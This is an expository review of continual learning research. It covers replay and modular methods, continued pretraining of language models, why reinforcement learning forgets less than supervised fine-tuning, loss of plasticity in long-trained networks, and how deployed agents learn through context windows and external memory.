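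The survey *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a general trade-off between separate modules and replay. Separate modules prevent interference between tasks, but learning one task then helps less with others, and the modules take up more storage as tasks accumulate and slightly slow the model down in use. Replay needs more storage during training but does not slow the model down afterwards.

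### The methods side by side

*FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these approaches on the same small model, Qwen3-0.6B. All used LoRA, and the replay methods stored 2% of each task's training data. The table gives the average score across all tasks after training on the last one. Joint training on all the tasks at once stands in for full retraining.

| Method | 5 classification tasks | 15-task sequence | 15 text-generation tasks |
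|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.2 | 36.0 | 8.2 |
| EWC | 51.0 | 44.8 | 32.9 |
| O-LoRA | 59.4 | 54.1 | 23.7 |
| Simple mixed replay | 65.8 | 65.1 | 34.6 |
| FOREVER | 72.9 | 69.4 | 42.1 |
| Joint training | 77.4 | 77.8 | 48.2 |

Simple replay beat both EWC and O-LoRA on every benchmark, though its lead over EWC on the generation tasks was small. EWC did better than O-LoRA on some tasks and worse on others, so neither is clearly the better choice when no old data is available.

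FOREVER improves on simple replay partly by changing its timing. A fixed number of training steps can alter a model a lot or a little, depending on the learning rate and batch size, so Feng and colleagues measure time by the distance that the weights travel:

τ = Σ ‖w_t − w_{t−1}‖

FOREVER defines one "day" as the distance the weights move in the first 24 steps of a task. It replays old examples on days 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 and so on, a schedule borrowed from research on human memory. If the weights move by 0.6 in the first 24 steps, for example, the first four replays happen when the total distance reaches 0.6, 1.2, 2.4 and 4.2. During replay, FOREVER also penalises departures from the weights at the end of the previous task, more strongly when the weights have been changing fast.

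These additions raised scores by 4 to 8 points over simple replay. The gain can't be attributed to timing alone, because FOREVER also adds the weight penalty. An earlier method with a similar memory-inspired schedule came within about 1.2 points of FOREVER on average. Joint training still scored 4.5 to 8.4 points higher, so a 2% buffer recovered much of the loss but not all.

### Continued pretraining of large language models

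Developers often update a large language model by continued pretraining, which means predicting the next token in a new body of text, starting from the existing weights. Pretraining usually ends with a very low learning rate, after a gradual decline such as

rate at step t = min + ½(max − min)[1 + cos(πt/T)]

where T is the last step. At the final rate, the model would learn new material very slowly. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, set out what became a standard recipe. They raise the learning rate again over a short warm-up, lower it along the same kind of curve, and replace a small share of the new text with old text, so that replay adds no computing. In their tests, this roughly matched retraining from scratch on the combined data.

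Marek and colleagues found that small models forgot less at lower learning rates, but with diminishing returns, and each halving of an already low rate doubled the number of steps needed. Replay let them train at a high rate and finish sooner while avoiding most of the forgetting.

The amount of old text needed depends on how different the new text is and how much forgetting is acceptable. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2025) trained models on English, then French, then German. The table shows the final loss on each language, where lower is better.

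| Model and share of replay | English | French | German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million weights, none | 4.70 | 2.40 | 2.60 | 3.23 |
| 99 million weights, 25% | 4.03 | 2.28 | 2.27 | 2.86 |
| 99 million weights, 50% | 3.60 | 2.00 | 2.36 | 2.65 |
| 560 million weights, none | 4.20 | 2.10 | 2.40 | 2.90 |

With 25% replay, the small model did slightly better on average than a model more than five times its size without replay. Increasing replay to 50% improved English and French performance further but made performance on German, the newest language, slightly worse. German performance was still better than with no replay, in line with Kotha and Liang's finding.

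Replaying a smaller share of old data can be useful when the new data is closer to the old. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on biographies kept a substantial amount of their earlier knowledge with only 10% replay. None of these results establishes a universal minimum, so developers have to try several shares on a small model or a short run first.

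### When is full retraining worth it?

Updating a model with replay takes less compute than retraining it from scratch and sometimes works nearly as well. In *Continual Learning Strategies for 3D Engineering Regression Problems* (2025), replay performed about as well as retraining on some of the nine benchmarks, which were built from five engineering datasets.

*Continual Model Routing in Evolving Model Hubs* (2026) compares ways to update a system that decides which of many AI models should handle a request. Updating it with 10% replay took 47% less computation than retraining from scratch, and 45% less than continuing to train on all the data collected so far. At 50 times the scale of the benchmark, the saving over retraining would exceed $170,000 a year. Retraining was still more accurate, so the choice depends on how much errors matter.

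In other cases, the old data is not available in full. *Drift-adaptive Representation Preservation for Domain-Incremental Learning* (2026) lists growing storage costs, privacy concerns and restrictions on keeping old images as the main limits of replay. These limits apply even more strongly to full retraining. EWC, distillation and self-generated replay don't need an archive of old examples. But a language model can reproduce passages it has memorised, so generating replay data doesn't necessarily satisfy a duty to delete the originals.

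Machines in high-volume manufacturing generate so much data that keeping all of it and retraining repeatedly is often infeasible. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied models at Bosch that use sensor data to plan maintenance. Over five years, the data came to cover 25 product configurations. Each new configuration required an update, but the models also had to keep working for earlier configurations, which stayed in production.

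Feuerriegel compared continual learning methods with plain fine-tuning, a separate model for each configuration, and methods for domain adaptation and online learning. The continual methods predicted better and lowered cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to these baselines. This is strong evidence for continual learning over the alternatives tested, but the 40% doesn't measure how close the continual methods came to a model trained on the full history.

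An update can also be worse than no update. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Domain Adaptation via Knowledge Recasting*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on four areas of mathematics in turn. Its average score on those areas fell from 26.3% to 20.0%, and its score on a separate test of school mathematics fell from 63.0% to 7.6%. With their method, which adds a description of a familiar procedure to each new problem, the scores fell less, to 25.1% and 39.2%. A Llama model of the same size improved on the four areas, from 8.7% to 20.3% without their method and 22.8% with it, so a training method that helps one model can harm another.

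## Why does reinforcement learning often cause less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning?

Most of the fine-tuning described so far was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce a fixed set of example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and a program scores them, for instance by checking a calculation. In 2025 several groups found that RL usually damages old abilities much less than SFT does, even when both methods teach the new task equally well. The leading explanation is that RL changes the model's behaviour less, because it can only strengthen answers that the model already gives. Later experiments support part of this explanation, but training on a model's own answers doesn't always prevent forgetting.

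### Two training objectives

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. The two methods minimise

SFT loss = −average of log π(y|x), over answers y from the examples

RL loss = −average of A(x, y) log π(y|x), over answers y from the current model

The advantage A(x, y) is the reward for answer y minus the average reward for the model's answers to the same prompt x. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt and divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

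Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of an example answer no matter how unlikely the model was to produce it, but reinforcement learning can't directly reinforce an answer that the model never produces. Training on outputs the current model has just produced is called on-policy training.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6, a correct answer A with probability 0.3 and another correct answer B with probability 0.1. The SFT examples happen to contain only B. If the model has one adjustable score per answer and converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way, an average training step changes the scores in these proportions:

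| | Wrong answer | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on B | −0.60 | −0.30 | +0.90 |
| RL, reward 1 for any correct answer | −0.24 | +0.18 | +0.06 |

SFT pushes A down although A is correct, while RL raises both correct answers.

The KL divergence shows how far each method can move the model. Removing the wrong answer and keeping A and B in their old ratio of 3:1 gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, so

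KL(new‖base) = 0.75 ln(0.75/0.3) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.1) = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92

Training until the model always answers B gives a divergence of ln(1/0.1) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30. This model and the one with the 3:1 split are both always right, but the always-B model has moved much further from the base model. The 3:1 split is the closest a fully correct model can get to the base. Ordinary RL steps would not produce exactly that split, because they raise A's score faster than B's, but even a model that always answered A would have a divergence of only ln(1/0.3) ≈ 1.20.

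### Forgetting and distance from the base model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) proposed that this difference in distance explains the difference in forgetting. They trained separate copies of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small chat model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained a robot model to pick up a can in simulation. The RL reward depended only on success or failure, and they used no KL penalty to hold the model near its starting point.

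To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering abilities such as common sense, general knowledge and programming, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers. Since the learning rate and other settings affect forgetting, they trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs. With RL, performance on the old tasks stayed nearly level as the new skill improved. With SFT, it fell, most sharply after training on mathematics. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, so using a larger model didn't solve the problem.

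RL on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so the researchers also built a toy problem, ParityMNIST. They first trained a small network to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. For digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a picture of a 4. They then trained the network on digits alone and tracked its accuracy on clothing. In one SFT version, every even digit had the label 0 and every odd digit the label 1. RL, which rewarded any label of the right parity, again caused less forgetting.

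In the toy problem, across about 500 runs per method, the KL divergence between the base and fine-tuned networks on the new task predicted forgetting, whichever method was used. A quadratic curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% in the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less well in the toy problem, with R² between 0.34 and 0.58, even with the Fisher weighting that EWC uses. The KL divergence is also practical because developers can compute it during training without old data.

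This law uses KL(base‖new), the opposite direction from the calculation above. In the three-answer example, it is infinite for any model that never gives the wrong answer, because the base model gives that answer 60% of the time. If each answer that training suppresses keeps a probability of 1%, the divergence is 2.09 for the 3:1 split and 3.25 for B alone. The 3:1 split has the lower divergence in both directions, but the values for the two directions aren't interchangeable.

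### Giving SFT better answers

RL might still protect old skills in some other way and only happen to produce a low KL divergence. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues used the toy problem, where they could calculate the fully correct label distribution closest to the base model for every image. This "oracle" distribution keeps the base model's relative probabilities for the correct labels, like the 3:1 split above. SFT on labels from it preserved more old knowledge than RL did.

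The oracle experiment changes the training answers but keeps the SFT method the same. It shows that SFT need not forget more than RL, and that how much it forgets can depend on which correct answers it trains on. In a further test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between new-task performance and forgetting.

Nobody can list every correct answer to a typical language-model prompt, but it is still possible to sample from the oracle distribution by having a model answer many times and using a program to discard the wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to the nearest fully correct model, provided that each round of training fits the accepted answers closely enough. The proof also requires a simple mathematical family of models to which neural networks generally don't belong, so it explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee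 anything about a real model.

### Fresh answers matter

Unlike SFT, RL trains on the model's own answers and learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these two differences separately on the chemistry task. A version of RL that learned only from the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A method that learned from both right and wrong answers from outside sources behaved like SFT.

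In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in other models and tasks. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
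| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions.

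One of their experiments fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory. They sampled five answers to each prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones, and used them for SFT. According to the theory, this should cause little forgetting, because the answers come from the oracle distribution. But after this training on general-knowledge questions, a small Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 after RL. Its KL divergence was 39.3, compared with 4.1 for RL, so the training had not reached the nearest correct model. This is probably because repeated training on a few answers teaches the model their exact wording. When the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared.

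KL divergence was also a weaker predictor of forgetting here, with a correlation of 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27). This is probably partly because the correlation pooled different tasks, whose KL values differed by factors of hundreds. But even within a single task, higher divergence did not always mean more forgetting. On arithmetic puzzles, a small Qwen model lost 19.5 points at a divergence of 896 but 29.5 points at 847.

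### A theory of two behaviours

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a model that produces an old behaviour with probability β and a new one with probability 1 − β. If the two behaviours don't overlap, SFT on new data alone minimises

ln[1/(1 − β)] + (error in the new behaviour)

The first term is 1.61 when β is 0.8, 0.69 when β is 0.5, and zero when β is zero. Training therefore removes the old behaviour completely, even if the model already performs the old and new behaviours perfectly. If a fraction λ of the training data shows the old behaviour, the best β is λ, which is why replay works in this model.

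RL reaches a mixture that keeps the old behaviour only because the theory assumes that RL's target includes it. The result applies to RL with a suitable KL penalty, but doesn't explain why RL without one also preserved old skills in the experiments. The theory also leaves out prompts, so making one behaviour more likely makes the other less likely, whereas a language model can respond to different prompts in different ways.

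RL can cause forgetting even in this kind of model. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the model trained with RL began to lose the old behaviour when the new one was far from anything it initially did.

### A rival explanation

*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao et al., 2025) attributes RL's lower forgetting to selective updates. If all of a model's answers to a prompt receive the same reward, every advantage in GRPO is zero and the reward causes no update. RL therefore skips prompts that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, while SFT keeps training the model towards the example answer in both cases.

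In one experiment, a Qwen model with seven billion weights was trained on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. On average, a task's final score was 10.4 points below its best with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 2.3 points below with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On a separate test of general knowledge and reasoning, SFT reduced the score from 47.5% to 30.6%, while GRPO raised it slightly to 48.3%. SFT on all seven sets at once still reduced the general test score to 33.2%, so most of the drop didn't come from learning the tasks in sequence.

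The comparison probably overstates RL's advantage. Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for GRPO, and lower rates generally reduce forgetting. GRPO also learned some tasks less well, so it had less to forget. On questions about pathology images, for example, it reached only 41.3%, compared with 62.2% for SFT. These objections apply less to *RL's Razor*, which compared the methods across many settings and at matched levels of new-task performance.

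Chen and colleagues tested REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group. It usually caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, so GRPO's advantage formula can't be essential. But when failures get a reward of 0, REINFORCE, like GRPO, makes no update if every answer is wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out selective updates as part of the reason on-policy training changes a model less.

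Another result suggests that selective updates do not fully explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. When Lai and colleagues removed prompts that the model had failed on every attempt before training, average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Forgetting should not have increased if those prompts had contributed only noise.

### On-policy training without a reward

RL needs a way to score answers and a model that succeeds at least occasionally. It can't easily teach a fact the model has never seen. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tried to get the benefits of on-policy training from example answers alone.

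One method uses the same model as student and teacher. The student sees only the prompt and writes an answer. The teacher is a copy of the model that also sees a correct example. At each step of the student's answer, the teacher gives probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. On a tool-use task, the base model solved 42% of problems, and seeing the relevant examples raised this to 100%. The teacher's KL divergence from the base model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT.

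With self-distillation, a seven-billion-weight Qwen model learned three skills in sequence with little loss of the earlier ones, while SFT caused severe forgetting. When taught about natural disasters that happened after its original training, the model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly after self-distillation, compared with 80% after SFT. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times the computation and about four times the training time of SFT. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt, and it did worse than SFT with a three-billion-weight model.

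In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) instead gave the teacher feedback, such as an error message or a successful answer from the same model. Their method, SDPO, scored 48.8% on a programming benchmark, and GRPO scored 41.2%. The average score on unrelated tests fell from 43.5% to 42.4% with SDPO and to 41.8% with GRPO. This difference in forgetting is small, and the experiment involved only one new task.

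### When self-distillation fails

*Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a very different result with a longer sequence, training models on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order. After the first stage, SDPO with a frozen teacher scored 56.4% on competition mathematics, compared with 44.7% for GRPO. By the end, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any of this training. GRPO finished above its starting level in every category.

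The performance of another version of SDPO collapsed to almost zero after the third task. Its teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's at every step, so the student's errors could enter the teacher, which then reinforced them in the student. When Wang and colleagues updated the teacher only once every ten steps, the average score after mathematics training rose from 65.3% to 71.8%.

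Even a stable teacher can move a model further than necessary. In the three-answer example, a teacher that has seen B might give B with probability 0.8 and A with probability 0.2. Copying it produces a KL(new‖base) of 1.58, compared with 0.92 for the 3:1 split. Wang and colleagues prove that the extra distance (0.67, calculated from unrounded values) equals the divergence between the teacher's distribution and the one closest to the base model with the same success rate. A simple reward treats A and B alike, but copying the teacher also transfers the style and reasoning of whatever the teacher has seen.

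### What could reconcile the results?

Self-distillation can change a model less than SFT but more than RL. These changes could accumulate over successive tasks, which would explain why self-distillation preserved skills over three tasks in one study but lost them over four in another. However, the studies used different tasks, models and information for the teacher, so the number of tasks may not be the main reason.

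Forgetting after SFT varies just as much. Harmon and colleagues found low to moderate forgetting whether developers used SFT or RL to train base models to reason. This is consistent with the controlled experiments, because developers have little reason to release a model that has forgotten a lot, while many of the experiments trained on one narrow task and pushed SFT towards high scores.

The most plausible common factor is how much training changes the model's behaviour beyond what the new task requires. Training on fresh answers from the current model usually limits these extra changes, and a reward that accepts any correct answer limits them further. KL divergence on the new task measures some of these changes, but it can miss changes on other prompts. *RL's Razor* does not explain why a larger shift on the new task would damage old skills.

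## Why do networks that keep training become worse at learning?

A network that trains for long enough can lose plasticity, its ability to learn from new data within a fixed training budget. This differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned on earlier tasks, and either problem could occur without the other.

### Two thousand small tasks

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, turned ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, into a sequence of 2,000 tasks. In each task, a network was trained on 1,200 pictures to distinguish two kinds of object, then tested on 200 new ones. The pairs were random, so later tasks were no harder on average, but accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. That is about the level of a linear model, which has no hidden layers. The learning rate affected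 when the decline began, but performance ended up poor at every setting.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), the journal version, added a test in which a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. The network kept training on all the old kinds, which amounts to complete replay. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, but after 40 kinds it fell behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Even complete replay therefore doesn't guarantee plasticity.

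The collapse was worse in a simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every attempt. The floor and the ant's body never changed, but the training data did, because an agent's behaviour determines the data it learns from.

The Adam optimiser, dropout (which switches off random units during training) and a form of normalisation, all standard techniques, made the problem worse in a sequence of 800 digit-recognition tasks, each with the pixels scrambled in a new way. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the problem. Shrink and Perturb, which also adds small random changes to the weights, almost eliminated it, but both methods worked only within a narrow range of settings. The result for normalisation may not hold generally. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling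 (2026) found in *Load Balancing Neurons* that another form of normalisation, combined with L2 regularisation, kept accuracy high on the two-class ImageNet tasks.

### Dormant units and growing weights

Many networks use units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs plus a constant. Suppose a unit computes max(0, x − 2) and every input x lies between 0 and 1. Its output and gradient are always zero, so training can't activate it unless its inputs change. Researchers call such units dead and nearly inactive units dormant. In the scrambled-digit tasks, up to 25% of units died.

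A unit that is active for every input is also a problem, because it only passes on a weighted sum and adds no flexibility. Robine and colleagues add an adjustable offset to each unit's z. The program raises the offset by 0.001 when the unit is active too rarely and lowers it by the same amount when the unit is active too often. Aiming for activity on half of all inputs raised accuracy on the two-class ImageNet tasks by about one percentage point, even though the starting network had already kept most of its plasticity.

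Growing weights are a second suspected cause. In a network with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights before such a layer by a constant leaves the output unchanged but divides their gradient by that constant. Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, describe the result as a falling effective learning rate:

effective learning rate = (learning rate) / (size of the weights)

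If the weights double in size, the gradient halves. At the same learning rate, each step is then half as long, and only a quarter as long relative to the weights.

Large weights are not a reliable sign of lost plasticity. Robine and colleagues found that, in their version of the 100-class test, the networks with the most dormant units had the smallest weights, with a correlation of −0.95 across eight methods. All the networks were trained with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and dormant units receive no gradient to oppose it.

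### Weak directions in the weights

A layer's weight matrix stretches its input in some directions and shrinks it in others, by factors called singular values. During training, the error signal travels backwards through the same matrix, which scales it by the same factors. If one singular value is 3 and another is 0.01, a signal along the second direction reaches the earlier layers 300 times weaker than an equal signal along the first.

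Kastner and colleagues argue that training strengthens the directions that past tasks used, but new tasks may need different ones. In a convolutional network trained on a sequence of tasks, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the last.

To test whether this imbalance causes slow learning, Kastner and colleagues created new networks with different numbers of strong directions but the same overall weight size. Networks with fewer strong directions needed more steps to learn a set of digits. This experiment is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation would be, but the networks were small. They also prove that learning time in a simplified linear network must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the ratio. The slowdown this guarantees is mild, because each hundredfold increase in the ratio adds the same amount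 to the minimum learning time.

A similar bottleneck can form in a language model's output layer. For each predicted token, the error signal g has one entry per token in the vocabulary, and the rest of the network receives only Wᵀg, where W is the matrix of output embeddings. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, measure how much of the signal gets through:

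R = average of ‖Wᵀg‖² / ‖g‖²

They trained language models on about 100 million tokens of biomedical text. R fell for mathematics, programming and general instructions, and the models then learned those subjects more slowly, but neither happened for biomedical text. Restoring the original output layer recovered part of the lost learning ability and helped most where R had fallen furthest (a correlation of 0.83). However, restoring old weights can also bring back forgotten knowledge, so the experiment doesn't completely separate loss of plasticity from forgetting.

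### Resetting the least useful units

A new network has small, varied weights and few dead units. Continual backpropagation, the method that Dohare and colleagues developed, restores these properties in a few units at a time. After each training step, it updates a usefulness score u for every hidden unit:

u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w_out|

where h is the unit's output and the sum covers the sizes of its outgoing weights. A unit scores low if it is rarely active or if later units largely ignore it.

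At regular intervals, the program picks the lowest-scoring unit in a layer, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The new unit at first has no effect on the network's output. Its score starts at zero, so the program exempts it from further resets until it has had time to learn. In the 100-class test, this exemption lasted 1,000 steps, and the program replaced about one unit every 200 steps in a 512-unit layer.

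With continual backpropagation, the network learned the 5,000th two-class task better than the first. In the 100-class test, it showed no loss of plasticity compared with training from scratch. The walking ant also kept improving, but only with slight L2 regularisation added, because results without the regularisation depended heavily on the settings. Robine and colleagues later got higher accuracy on both image benchmarks with their activity control, so resetting units is not the only way to keep a network plastic.

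Resetting the whole network also restores plasticity, but it discards everything the network has learned. In *FIRE* (2026), a full reset performed poorly when language models continued pretraining, but not in tests on images.

### Controlling the weights directly

Weight decay is already standard in language-model training. At each step it subtracts a small share of every weight:

weight ← weight − (learning rate) × λ × weight

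Developers commonly set λ to 0.1. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion weights with different values of λ and then fine-tuned them. For four models trained on 20 tokens per weight, λ = 1.0 gave the best results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. For a model trained on 140 tokens per weight, 0.3 gave the best results after fine-tuning, even though 0.1 gave a lower pretraining loss. But these experiments compare models after a single round of fine-tuning, so they don't show that stronger weight decay prevents a decline in the ability to learn over very long training.

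Weight decay doesn't stop singular values from becoming unequal. Kastner and colleagues propose SingularClip, which periodically forces all singular values into the range from 1/c to c. With c = 2, singular values of 3 and 0.01 become 2 and 0.5, and their ratio falls from 300 to 4. Limiting only the largest values would let the small ones keep shrinking, while raising only the smallest would let the weights keep growing. SingularClip did well against other methods in image classification and reinforcement learning.

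### How long can a language model keep learning?

In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), of the AI company Zyphra, trained language models of eight sizes on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, in that order. Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of one language before moving to the next, and returned to English after Russian.

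After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, averaged its loss over that training, and then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was always new to the model. They also reset the optimiser before every language, which rules out outdated optimiser statistics, another suspected cause of plasticity loss.

At first, training on other languages usually helped the models learn Vietnamese. Later, every model got worse at it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues define the onset of plasticity loss as the point of best performance, which they located with extra tests within cycles. The formula they fitted is

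T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

where T is the number of 5-billion-token language blocks before onset and P is the number of weights, not counting embeddings. The last column of the table shows what the formula gives for each model.

| Weights (millions) | Observed onset (blocks) | Tokens before onset (billions) | Formula (blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 30 | 4 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 | 9 |
| 27 | 16 | 80 | 19 |
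| 39 | 18 | 90 | 25 |
| 53 | 54 | 270 | 32 |
| 83 | 54 | 270 | 46 |
| 106 | 62 | 310 | 56 |
| 314 | 118 | 590 | 138 |

Doubling a model's size delays the decline in learning by a factor of about 1.8, so larger models last longer, but less than in proportion to their size. The formula is approximate, and its prediction for the 53-million-weight model is far too early.

A model can still learn after onset. The 27-million-weight model performed best after about 80 billion tokens, but it took about 320 billion for its performance to fall below the level after the first cycle. The changes were also small. The largest model's average loss on Vietnamese improved by only a little over 1.5% before the decline began.

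The three smallest models also lost plasticity when Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained them on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so switching languages was not the only cause. The 27-million-weight model took 475 billion tokens to fall below its starting performance. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 320 billion above, because starting performance was measured after 5 billion tokens instead of 40 billion.

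The formula predicts onset after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and after about 9 trillion for one with 7 billion. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues point out that this fits a 2025 study by Springer and colleagues, who used ordinary pretraining data. In that study, models with 1 billion weights became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent decline at 2 trillion.

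### Is plasticity loss curable?

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a co-author of both papers by Dohare and colleagues, thinks better training methods can solve plasticity loss. The 2024 paper concludes that it is "not intrinsic to deep learning". Sutton and a former student, Khurram Javed, have since founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. Nichols (2026), in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*, reports that the lab hopes to run such an agent on just 20 watts.

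In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The experiments by Dohare and colleagues give this claim much less support than the one about plasticity, because the ImageNet test scored each task only right after the network had learned it, and the 100-class test kept all the old pictures in training.

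The Zyphra team found no single cause of the decline in its language models. In the 106-million-weight model, average weight size fell for 12 cycles while learning got worse. In the 53-million-weight model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became dormant, but the 12-million-weight model lost more plasticity with no rise in dormant units after the fifth cycle. Some attention heads, which select relevant earlier tokens, came to spread their attention almost evenly or fix it on very few tokens, but these changes didn't consistently match the decline either. The team didn't report singular values, so spectral collapse remains a possible explanation.

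Continual backpropagation could work even if the decline has no single cause, because it counters several suspected causes at once. But Dohare and colleagues tested it on images and simulated robots, and the Zyphra study, which shares an author (Hernandez-Garcia) with the Dohare papers, tested no remedies. The 12-million-weight model gives some reason to doubt the method, because replacing inactive units may do little when inactivity isn't the main problem.

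No one yet knows whether any of this matters for frontier models. By Zyphra's formula, a model with 100 billion weights would start to become worse at learning after about 81 trillion tokens, but such a model would be over 300 times larger than any Zyphra tested. Zyphra also kept the learning rate constant after each warm-up, whereas developers usually lower it during pretraining.

The kind of training may matter as well as the amount. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compared copies of a language model that had received identical rewards. The copies whose rewards depended on their own answers learned a new task faster than the others. A formula based only on model size and the number of training tokens would not account for this difference.

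## Can deployed language models learn from experience?

Deployed language models can learn from experience, but the gains vary widely between models and tasks and are sometimes zero. Developers usually freeze a model's weights before release, so most of this learning happens without further training. A deployed system can store what it learns in the text the model is currently reading, in notes or a database outside the model, or in the weights.

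Most research on the subject uses agents, which are language models that work through a task in steps with tools such as a command line. A program called a harness runs the model, carries out its actions and controls which text it receives as input.

### The context window

The context window is the text a model can take into account when it predicts the next token. A harness can fill it with a complete record of earlier tasks, including the model's actions, their results and any corrections. The model can then adapt its behaviour through in-context learning, without any change to its weights. This adaptation can't damage the model's old abilities, and clearing the window undoes it.

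However, when the window fills up, the harness drops the oldest text or replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction, and details are lost. A larger window often helps. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 worked on 42 long tasks with a window of either 200,000 or 1 million tokens. The larger window raised its score by 5.8 points out of 100 after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, even though the agent could save files with either window.

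Keeping more text in context before compaction can help one model and hurt another. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a test based on a board game, compared compaction at 250,000 tokens with compaction near the model's context limit. With earlier compaction, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower, but GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher.

A model can also draw poor conclusions from information that fits in its context window. Parth Asawa, a researcher at UC Berkeley, gives an example in a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026). An agent forecasting sales of bed frames in New York learned that its first forecast was too high, so it made a lower one, which was too low. It then went back to the first forecast instead of choosing a number in between.

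### Notes and other external memory

An external memory can hold notes that the agent writes, lessons that a program extracts from past tasks, or reusable code. It survives when the context window is cleared, and people can read and correct it. Before each new step, the harness copies some or all of it into the window. Mem0, for example, extracts short statements from what has happened and retrieves the ones most relevant to the current step.

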